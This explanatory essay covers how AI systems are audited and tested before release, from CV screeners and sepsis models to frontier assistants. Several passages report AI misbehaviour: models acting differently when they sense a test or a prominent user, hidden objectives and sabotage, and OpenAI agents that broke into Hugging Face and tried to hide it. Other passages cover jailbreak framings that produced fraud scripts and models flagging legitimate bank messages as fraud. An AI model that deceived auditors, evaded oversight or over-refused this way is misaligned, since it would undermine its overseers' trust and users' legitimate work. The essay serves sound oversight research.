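Software can also pass an audit and then behave differently in use, even if nobody swaps it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran software that behaved differently in tests than on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that difference, but a learned model might acquire one in training without anyone intending it.

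There is some reason to worry that current models behave differently when they are tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but couldn't rule out that this was partly due to the model's awareness of being tested. This makes the test result less certain, but it doesn't show that the model deceives people more often when nobody is testing it.

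A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. Their experiments gave models the same tasks from users who appeared to be, for example, prominent AI researchers, unknown employees of the same organisations, celebrities or members of the public. When the user seemed to be a prominent figure in AI, Claude models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had just said they would. They also graded answers slightly more harshly, but refused borderline requests about as often.

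The differences were larger than average for a few people, and for one of them the models' stated confidence fell by 5 points. In a narrower comparison, most of 24 models from six families shifted in the same direction. The models' written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 per cent of trials in the main experiment, so an auditor reading it would rarely have noticed the effect. Zhong and colleagues think it unlikely that AI companies deliberately trained their models to do this.

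A shift of 1.4 points would overturn few audit verdicts, and slightly lower confidence with experts isn't necessarily a sign of concealment. But the finding suggests that auditors who always log in under their own names, or always use invented people at invented companies, may not see what ordinary users see. As a precaution, they could send the same requests from declared and ordinary-looking accounts and compare the answers. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the results from the declared accounts.

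### Auditing again

The simplest response to change is to repeat the audit with the old cases and some new ones. The old cases show whether the recorded answers have changed, and the new ones make it harder for a company to preserve only those answers. Repeating the audit works whatever caused the change, because the auditor examines the system as it is now.

The amount of work re-auditing takes depends on how often the system changes. Facchini used 5,400 requests to measure one model's bias on one pitch. Repeating that every week would take 280,800 requests a year, more than Facchini's whole study used for several models over 13 months. A computer can send the requests, but people still have to investigate surprising results and decide whether the verdict should change. For the assistant, a full audit after every update could become the largest part of the auditor's work.

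Facchini therefore recommends auditing again when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals, and wants each response to identify the version that produced it. Auditors can also check for changes themselves instead of relying entirely on providers to announce them. Hourly checks using Chauvin and colleagues' method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. If a check signals a change, auditors could then run a full audit.

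Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports testing a method that needs only the model's ordinary output on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. A dishonest provider might still recognise the checks and answer them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

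### Hiding the auditor's questions

Repeated audits don't help much if the company can recognise the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the words Japanese regulators used to search for scam adverts in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not tightened its general checks on advertisers.

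A company that knows the audit sample needs to falsify surprisingly few answers. The minimum is

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the sample

If the screener's true gap is 0.10, the limit is 0.05 and the sample contains 200 men and 200 women, the company can pass by falsifying ten of the 400 decisions. The auditor can try to catch this by including cases whose real decisions it already knows, perhaps from submitting them earlier as an ordinary applicant. With 20 such cases that the company can't recognise, the chance that at least one was falsified is 1 − (1 − 10/400)²⁰, or about 40 per cent.

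In an oblivious audit, the company doesn't learn which cases the auditor checks. The company and the auditor first agree on a much larger set of cases than the auditor will check, say 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The company records a decision for every case and commits cryptographically to the whole list, so it can't change it later. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the decisions using private information retrieval, a technique for getting entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor sees no more decisions than in an ordinary audit, which limits what the company must reveal about its model.

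The company now has to reduce the gap across the full set. Changing 50 of the 2,000 decisions would bring the gap down to the limit of 0.05, but the gap in a random sample of 400 would still exceed that limit about half the time. A more cautious company might change 100 decisions to remove the gap entirely. That would falsify 5 per cent of the decisions instead of 2.5, and raise the chance of being exposed by 20 known cases from about 40 per cent to about 64.

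Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on datasets about credit, reoffending and hate speech, with a company that wanted to hide half its gap. The chance of detection roughly doubled in most settings. With 50 known cases, it rose from 68 to 90 per cent for race in the reoffending data, but only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent for language in the hate speech data, where the gap was tiny and one group was small. The doubling depends on how cautious the company is. In all seven settings, the figures correspond to a company that removes its entire gap across the larger set, whereas one willing to risk failing the audit could falsify fewer decisions.

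The cryptography is fast. Retrieving an entry took from about a thousandth of a second to under four seconds, depending on the size of the database. Getting the company to take part and agreeing on a set of cases that resembles real use are harder. Past applications could serve as the cases for the CV screener. For the assistant, the two sides would have to agree on thousands of requests, and the company could still prepare its model to answer those requests well.

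### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can also link the audited model to later answers. After the audit, the company publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the company to one set of parameters without revealing them. For a later answer, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the model with this fingerprint produces that answer from the given input and reveals nothing else. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software first rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications. The checker can then verify a short proof about that series without repeating the whole calculation.

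Proofs are slow to produce for large models. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow to cover every answer from a popular assistant. An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample, provided the company has already committed itself to all its answers. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 would very probably expose a company that used a different model for 1 per cent of its answers. At three minutes per proof, the sample would take 15 hours of computing.

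Running the model on secure hardware that certifies which program is running takes less computation, but the auditor must then trust the hardware's manufacturer. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, where a company must prove something about particular decisions while keeping its model and data confidential. A rejected applicant's complaint about the CV screener would be a good example, since the dispute concerns one decision and the model is fairly small.

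A proof covers only what the company committed to. If the commitment includes the assistant's parameters but not its system prompt, the company can change the prompt and still produce valid proofs. A proof also would not reveal that a model answers auditors differently from other users, because the same parameters would produce both kinds of answer. When the developer releases a legitimate update, the new fingerprint shows that the audited model has been replaced, but someone still has to audit the new one.

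For the CV screener, an auditor with access to the employer's computers could skip most of this. The auditor could compute a hash of the file that holds the audited parameters and later check that the file in use has the same hash.

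## What auditors can learn from access to the model and the company

When testing leaves too much unknown, an auditor may want to look inside the system instead. This often works for a program that a person wrote, but an auditor can have a learned model's complete mechanism and still not know what the model will do.

### Having the parameters without understanding them

A simple CV screener could multiply each of 20 features, such as years of experience, by a weight and add up the results. An auditor who saw a large negative weight on "attended a women's college" would know how that feature affects every CV that has it. The parameters of large models have no such labels. An auditor would learn little from reading the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, because each one affects the answer only in combination with many others.

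The parameters let an auditor calculate the model's answer to any input, but the auditor can already get those answers through black-box access. To learn how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried, the auditor needs a description of the mechanism that is accurate and short enough to reason about. Some mechanisms, such as good hash functions, seem to have no such description.

Language models are more regular than hash functions. Interpretability researchers look for patterns that match human concepts in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and answer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite evidence that language models represent space and time internally, and that some networks represent something like truth along a consistent direction in their activations. They also acknowledge that these methods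 are imperfect, and that nobody yet knows how to extend a thorough analysis from simple tasks to a whole large model.

### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access makes failures easier to find. With the parameters, an auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can use them to find the changes that bring the model closest to failing, rather than varying requests by trial and error. This works best with images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly, but researchers have adapted the method to text. It can produce strings of apparent nonsense that make a model misbehave and that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

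Outsiders can gain some of this advantage by using open models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that its safety training has hidden. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a large language model's safety training. Suppose a model refuses to write attack code, but writes working attack code after a little training of this kind. A few examples could hardly have taught it the skill, so it probably had the skill all along. This finding matters most if criminals could retrain the model too, for instance after stealing it. It doesn't show whether people who can only use the chat window could get the model to write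 such code.

Casper and colleagues also argue that inspecting a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure won't happen. In their example, an auditor worries that a model panders to conservative and liberal users. Black-box tests can only add examples in which it doesn't. But if a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably lacks the information it would need to treat them differently.

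I doubt that such a test would often come out so neatly.

After a model reads "I'm a conservative", its activations will almost certainly carry that information, because the model needs it to follow the conversation. Finding the information wouldn't show that the model panders. If one classifier fails to find it, a better one still might.

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the trained model to determine which an auditor can't do without. The first three can all reveal problems. Around 2017, for example, Facebook began to weight emoji reactions five times as heavily as "likes" in its news feed. The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material, but Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019. An audit of the training procedure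 might have made Facebook justify the weighting earlier. Yet the same data, procedure or architecture can lead to models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who wants to know how a system behaves needs the trained model itself.

Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access to the trained model as the minimum for an audit. Such access exposes few trade secrets, can be given before release and lets auditors use the same test on different systems. They see no clear need for greater access when auditors calculate the impact ratios in New York City's law, provided that the auditors know which applicants to test.

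These positions overlap. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't establish what developers intended, whether they followed good practice or what an injured person needs for redress. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They differ mainly over how much more access auditors should ask for, which should depend on the conclusion the audit has to support. Queries are enough to estimate how often the CV screener invites women, but they are weak evidence that the assistant never helps with a cyberattack. Deeper access helps auditors find counterexamples more than it helps them prove there are none.

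Companies resist deeper access partly because auditors might leak models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze models through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters, or hosting auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors. Auditors could also accept legal duties of confidentiality, as financial auditors do. A suitable interface is still hard to design because some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

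### Trading access for data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained for one audit task. They varied how deep its access to the model went, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, their measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the score or word probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layers (the successive stages of the calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

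| | Fairness gaps | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
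| Deepest access | Three hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data to have fairness gaps of different sizes. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and a black-box auditor can already see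 those outputs. The benefit of computing power may come partly from using a neural network as the auditor, since subtracting one average from another takes almost no computing power.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite decision. For example, an employer might report the screener's result for an accepted CV in place of its result for a rejected one. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its chance of rating a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final decision, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data it had. On average, seeing the numerical score behind the decision added 0.08 to the probe's result, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and seeing the one nearest the input added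 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

The probe used only the internal numbers that the developer reported. An auditor who had the parameters could rerun the query and expose the substitution directly, provided those were the parameters in use.

The lies in the third task came from an existing collection of transcripts. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

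Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with this one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma.

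Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on three kinds of lie that they hadn't trained them to detect. In the first, the model denied knowing something after a user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, under similar pressure, it chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For the changed answers, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. When the probes could see hidden layers, training them on more transcripts usually lowered their scores on new lies slightly.

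The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lied for another reason. An auditor who tested such a probe only on the kinds of lies it was trained on would have trusted it far too much. Even with access to the activations, someone still has to list the lies that matter and collect labelled examples of them.

The experiments suggest that if a company refuses to share a model's internals, a regulator could bargain for more queries instead. This would work well for auditing fairness gaps, but in the experiments it would not have helped at all to detect manipulated answers. The exact figures may not carry over to other audits, since two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and better probes might achieve more with the same resources.

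Goyal and colleagues also mention an auditing game, an exercise in which researchers give a model a flaw and challenge auditors to find it. In the game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the model had a hidden objective. Auditors with both the parameters and the training data uncovered it, while a team that could only send queries didn't. This supports the case for deeper access, but doesn't show whether the parameters or the data made the difference. Another limitation is that auditors in such a game know the model has a flaw.

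### Auditing the company

Access to training data is part of what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and uses a system. This information also includes documents, code and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor can use it to decide what to test for. If the CV screener learned from the decisions of three recruiters in one office, the auditor can test whether it reproduces those recruiters' prejudices.

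Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because they worry about "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part gives a wrong impression of the rest. An auditor might find the public assistant safe while the developer's staff use an unreleased version with much broader permissions. The assistant might refuse to plan a crime in one conversation but supply the pieces across several. Or the company might protect its public service well but leave its parameters so poorly secured that a thief could run the model without safeguards. Auditors would also check how the company uses its computers, since an unexplained gap in the records could point to an undisclosed model.

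No audit could check all of this equally well, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Intended confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Weeks to a few months | Finds glaring problems in one system, but relies heavily on the company's statements |
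| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to internals, plus test logs, safety documents, records of decisions and staff interviews | Months at least | Finds negligence and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any process | Several years | Finds most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception |
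| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Continuous | Finds deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources |

The levels grade confidence in the finding, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. They assigned a degree of confidence to each level by judgement rather than by measuring how often audits detect problems.

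*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power, describes a weakness of auditing an organisation's procedures. According to a case study published by REF, Britain's periodic assessment of university research, Power argued that organisations created more and more quantitative performance measures to become auditable. He also argued that "value-for-money" audits promised to examine outcomes and whether policies worked, but tended to examine costs and whatever outputs were easy to measure.

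An AI developer could likewise produce a signed checklist for every release, which would be evidence only that someone had signed it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o had gone through OpenAI's checks, so an auditor who only confirmed that the checks took place might have found nothing wrong. In a later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power notes that auditing requirements keep expanding despite widespread criticism. Existing theories explain this partly by the legitimacy that audits confer, which an organisation can gain even if the audit achieves little.

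Brundage and colleagues also fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's own tests, ask staff how they make decisions in practice, and compare the answers with the written policy. Auditors could also choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. This is a reasonable but incomplete reply to Power. It combines the paperwork with direct evidence of performance, but one of the paper's sample conclusions for AAL-2 is that the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule, which could be true even if those tests measure the wrong thing.

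### The terms of an actual investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident is one example of the access companies grant in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and addressed seven agreed questions about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would be effective.

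OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own staff. They did get about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. These records were probably more useful for finding out what the agents had done than the model's parameters would have been. But there was too much to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it.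 Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled the researchers.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, but it invited the researchers back twice and provided a much fuller set after they pointed out gaps. METR praised this openness and thought it greatly improved the report. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

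The investigation doesn't fit neatly into the assurance levels, which Brundage and colleagues designed for audits of companies rather than single incidents. It was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, but its access to internal records and staff was closer to AAL-2. It differed most from AAL-3 in scope, since auditors at that level could examine any area that concerned them, including the safeguards and remedies that this agreement excluded.

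## Testing before release

METR's researchers arrived at OpenAI after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Pre-deployment testing is meant to find such problems before release.

### The gate and its two errors

A test works as a condition for release only if people settle four things beforehand. The developer needs a claim to prove, for instance that a new version of the assistant makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 per cent of office tasks. It also needs test conditions (which tasks, which tools, how many attempts) and a threshold for passing. Finally, someone must have the power to stop the release. OpenAI's checks on the sycophantic GPT-4o lacked a threshold at which its experts' doubts would have delayed the release.

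A release test can fail by passing a harmful system or by blocking a sound one. Suppose a version with a failure rate of 2 per cent is harmful and one with a rate of 0.5 per cent is sound. The developer doesn't know which it has, so it runs the version on a sample of tasks and releases it only if the number of failures stays within a set limit.

| Tasks tried | Failures allowed | Chance of passing the harmful version | Chance of blocking the sound version |
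|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2% | 63% |
| 200 | 2 | 24% | 8% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |

With 200 tasks, the developer can lower the chance of releasing a bad system only by raising the chance of blocking a good one. With 1,000 tasks it can make both chances small, though testing for failures as rare as one in a million would take the much larger samples that the rule of three implies. The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. Harm from blocking a good system is harder to see, because the people it would have helped usually never find out, while people harmed by a bad release may complain or sue.

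### What a test adds to an audit

An audit of a system in use may find a harm that has already affected thousands of people. A good release test can prevent such a harm before it affects anyone, but the test must be safe, because testing can also cause harm, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

A gate can also put the burden of proof on the developer. An auditor who presumes compliance has to pass the CV screener when there is too little data to show a violation. A release rule could instead bar the screener from use until the employer shows that the ratio is above 0.8. Weak evidence then delays the release, which gives the employer a reason to collect more. An auditor can also presume a violation, but the screener may keep rejecting people during the dispute.

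The third advantage is that the developer can isolate the cause of a change. If the share of women who get invitations falls in March, the cause may be a new version of the screener, different applicants or a reworded job advertisement. Before release, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same CVs, so that any difference in the decisions comes from the version. It can test the assistant in the same way by removing one tool or changing one line of the system prompt.

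### When the mix of tasks changes

Controlled conditions also make a test less like ordinary use. Suppose that the assistant fails on 0.1 per cent of routine tasks and 5 per cent of hard ones, and that a tenth of the test tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate in the test is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

After release, people give it more difficult work, and four tenths of the tasks are hard:

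0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%

The failure rate has more than tripled, from 5,900 to 20,600 per million tasks, although nobody has changed the model. If the limit was 1 per cent, the assistant passed comfortably, but its failure rate then rose to just over twice the limit. It would have exceeded the limit once hard tasks made up about 18 per cent of the total.

A successful assistant may lead users to bring it harder tasks. Someone who has had good results with short emails may try it on a contract. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs and find uses for it that nobody intended. The opposite mistake is also possible. If hard tasks had made up 40% of the developer's test but only 10% of what users brought, the test would have blocked an assistant that met the limit in practice.

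Developers can reduce the problem by publishing a separate failure rate for each kind of task, so that a law firm and a school can each work out the rate for its own mix of tasks. This works only if the developer knew which tasks were hard and tested enough of them, and if the assistant behaves in use as it did in testing. The 5 per cent may be an average over tasks of very different difficulty.

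### A sepsis model that passed its own test

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

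In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis model, using records of 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan researchers got 0.63.

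In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 (7 per cent) whose doctors hadn't already given them antibiotics in time. Hospitals had used it routinely without recognising how badly it performed. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts for one patient at a time and can't judge from them how a model performs across a population.

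Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis in its tests. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore get credit for recognising sepsis that a doctor had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study.

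Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all adjusted it this way. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. With the alarm set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

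The new version is clearly better, but its results varied widely between sites. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At a setting of 37, the first site would have missed more cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital, so part of the variation between sites may come from differences in their mix of cases.

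The researchers would have liked to run both versions silently, without showing alerts to anyone, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for care. A silent trial is easiest before anyone relies on a system. Showing the alerts could have made the model look more accurate, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

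Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still using the first. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the second version saved lives.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that came closer to testing results for patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

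The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate reflects the whole screening process, because it would rise if the AI missed tumours, if radiologists trusted it too much, or if cancers that the second reader used to catch now went unnoticed.

Under the researchers' protocol, AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out its being more than 20 per cent worse than the standard method. It didn't have to be better. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the requirement that the upper end stay below 1.20.

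The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. Trials must be large when the outcome is rare. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports groups of 53,043 and 52,872 women, but the main result depended on roughly 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

Other results showed clearer benefits. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Sánchez reports from the trial's other analyses that cancers found at screening rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm), and it covered only one country's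 programme and one AI system.

These figures give some idea of the consequences of blocking a sound system. If the same difference held in a programme that screens a million women, waiting to adopt AI would leave about 1,400 cancers undetected at screening. Some of these cancers might never have caused harm, and others would be found later. But a programme that demanded proof of fewer deaths before adopting AI would have to weigh that delay against the extra certainty.

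Both medical systems had evidence of accuracy, but of different kinds. The sepsis studies compared a model's predictions with hospital records, while the Swedish trial compared women's outcomes under two ways of working. The trial assigned women at random, so differences between the women themselves are unlikely to explain the difference in outcomes.

### The European Union's gate

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a "high-risk" AI system on the market. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Hiring tools such as the CV screener count as high-risk.

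The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer's screener already in service before the first date must meet the requirements only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

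For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide to the procedure, includes employment, education, law enforcement and migration in this group. The procedure doesn't involve a notified body, the Act's term for an approved outside assessor, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its quality management system, then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system complies. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

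The screener's provider will therefore have a legal duty to test its claims, but nobody outside the company has to agree before release. A careful provider may find and correct a problem this way, but a careless one can approve a poor system by choosing a convenient definition of success, much as happened in Epic's validation. Authorities can investigate and impose fines later, but applicants may have lost jobs by then. The Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. An employer and a provider could use this to run something like the Swedish trial, but the Act doesn't require it.

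The assistant fits this scheme poorly because the high-risk categories mostly depend on what a system is for. The 2026 amendments make the EU's AI Office responsible for testing some systems before release, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But this applies only to high-risk systems that already require an outside assessment. Since most uses don't require one, the office's tests will probably cover biometric systems more than chat assistants. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require outside approval before release.

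### Testing frontier models

Developers of frontier models mostly control the tests that decide whether their models are released, though they sometimes invite outsiders to take part. The reliability of these tests is hard to judge because few people have measured their error rates. The sabotage experiment by Treutlein and colleagues is a partial exception. Its procedure correctly classified all three saboteurs and both harmless models, but so small a sample can't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate as high as 63 per cent for such saboteurs or a false alarm rate as high as 78 per cent for harmless models.

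Outside testers also need time and suitable access. METR had six days at OpenAI and could read transcripts but not query the main model, which suited a study of what the agents had already done. To judge what a model will do after release, a team would above all need to try it, preferably in the version and with the tools that users will get. Brundage and colleagues expect even their lightest level of audit to take weeks or months, so a developer that wants outside advice has to allow for that time in its release schedule.

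The organisation that buys a model can test it again before deciding whether to deploy it, and it knows more than the developer about how its staff or customers will use the model. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) tested six commercial language models on work for Nigerian financial companies. One part of the test used 150 messages, of which 66 were safe, 26 suspicious and 58 scams. The other used 160 prompts designed to get the models to write fraudulent material, some of which presented the request as fiction or as an internal test.

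Several models classed most of the legitimate bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent. Models that resisted general requests for harmful content still wrote complete fraud scripts when the request had a particular framing. The standard safety tests that the researchers reviewed contain no Nigerian bank alerts, so a bank in Lagos could learn little about either problem from a good score on them. The safe messages imitated the banks' formats and weren't a sample of real traffic, so the exact error rates may differ in use. But the test was small enough for many buyers to copy.

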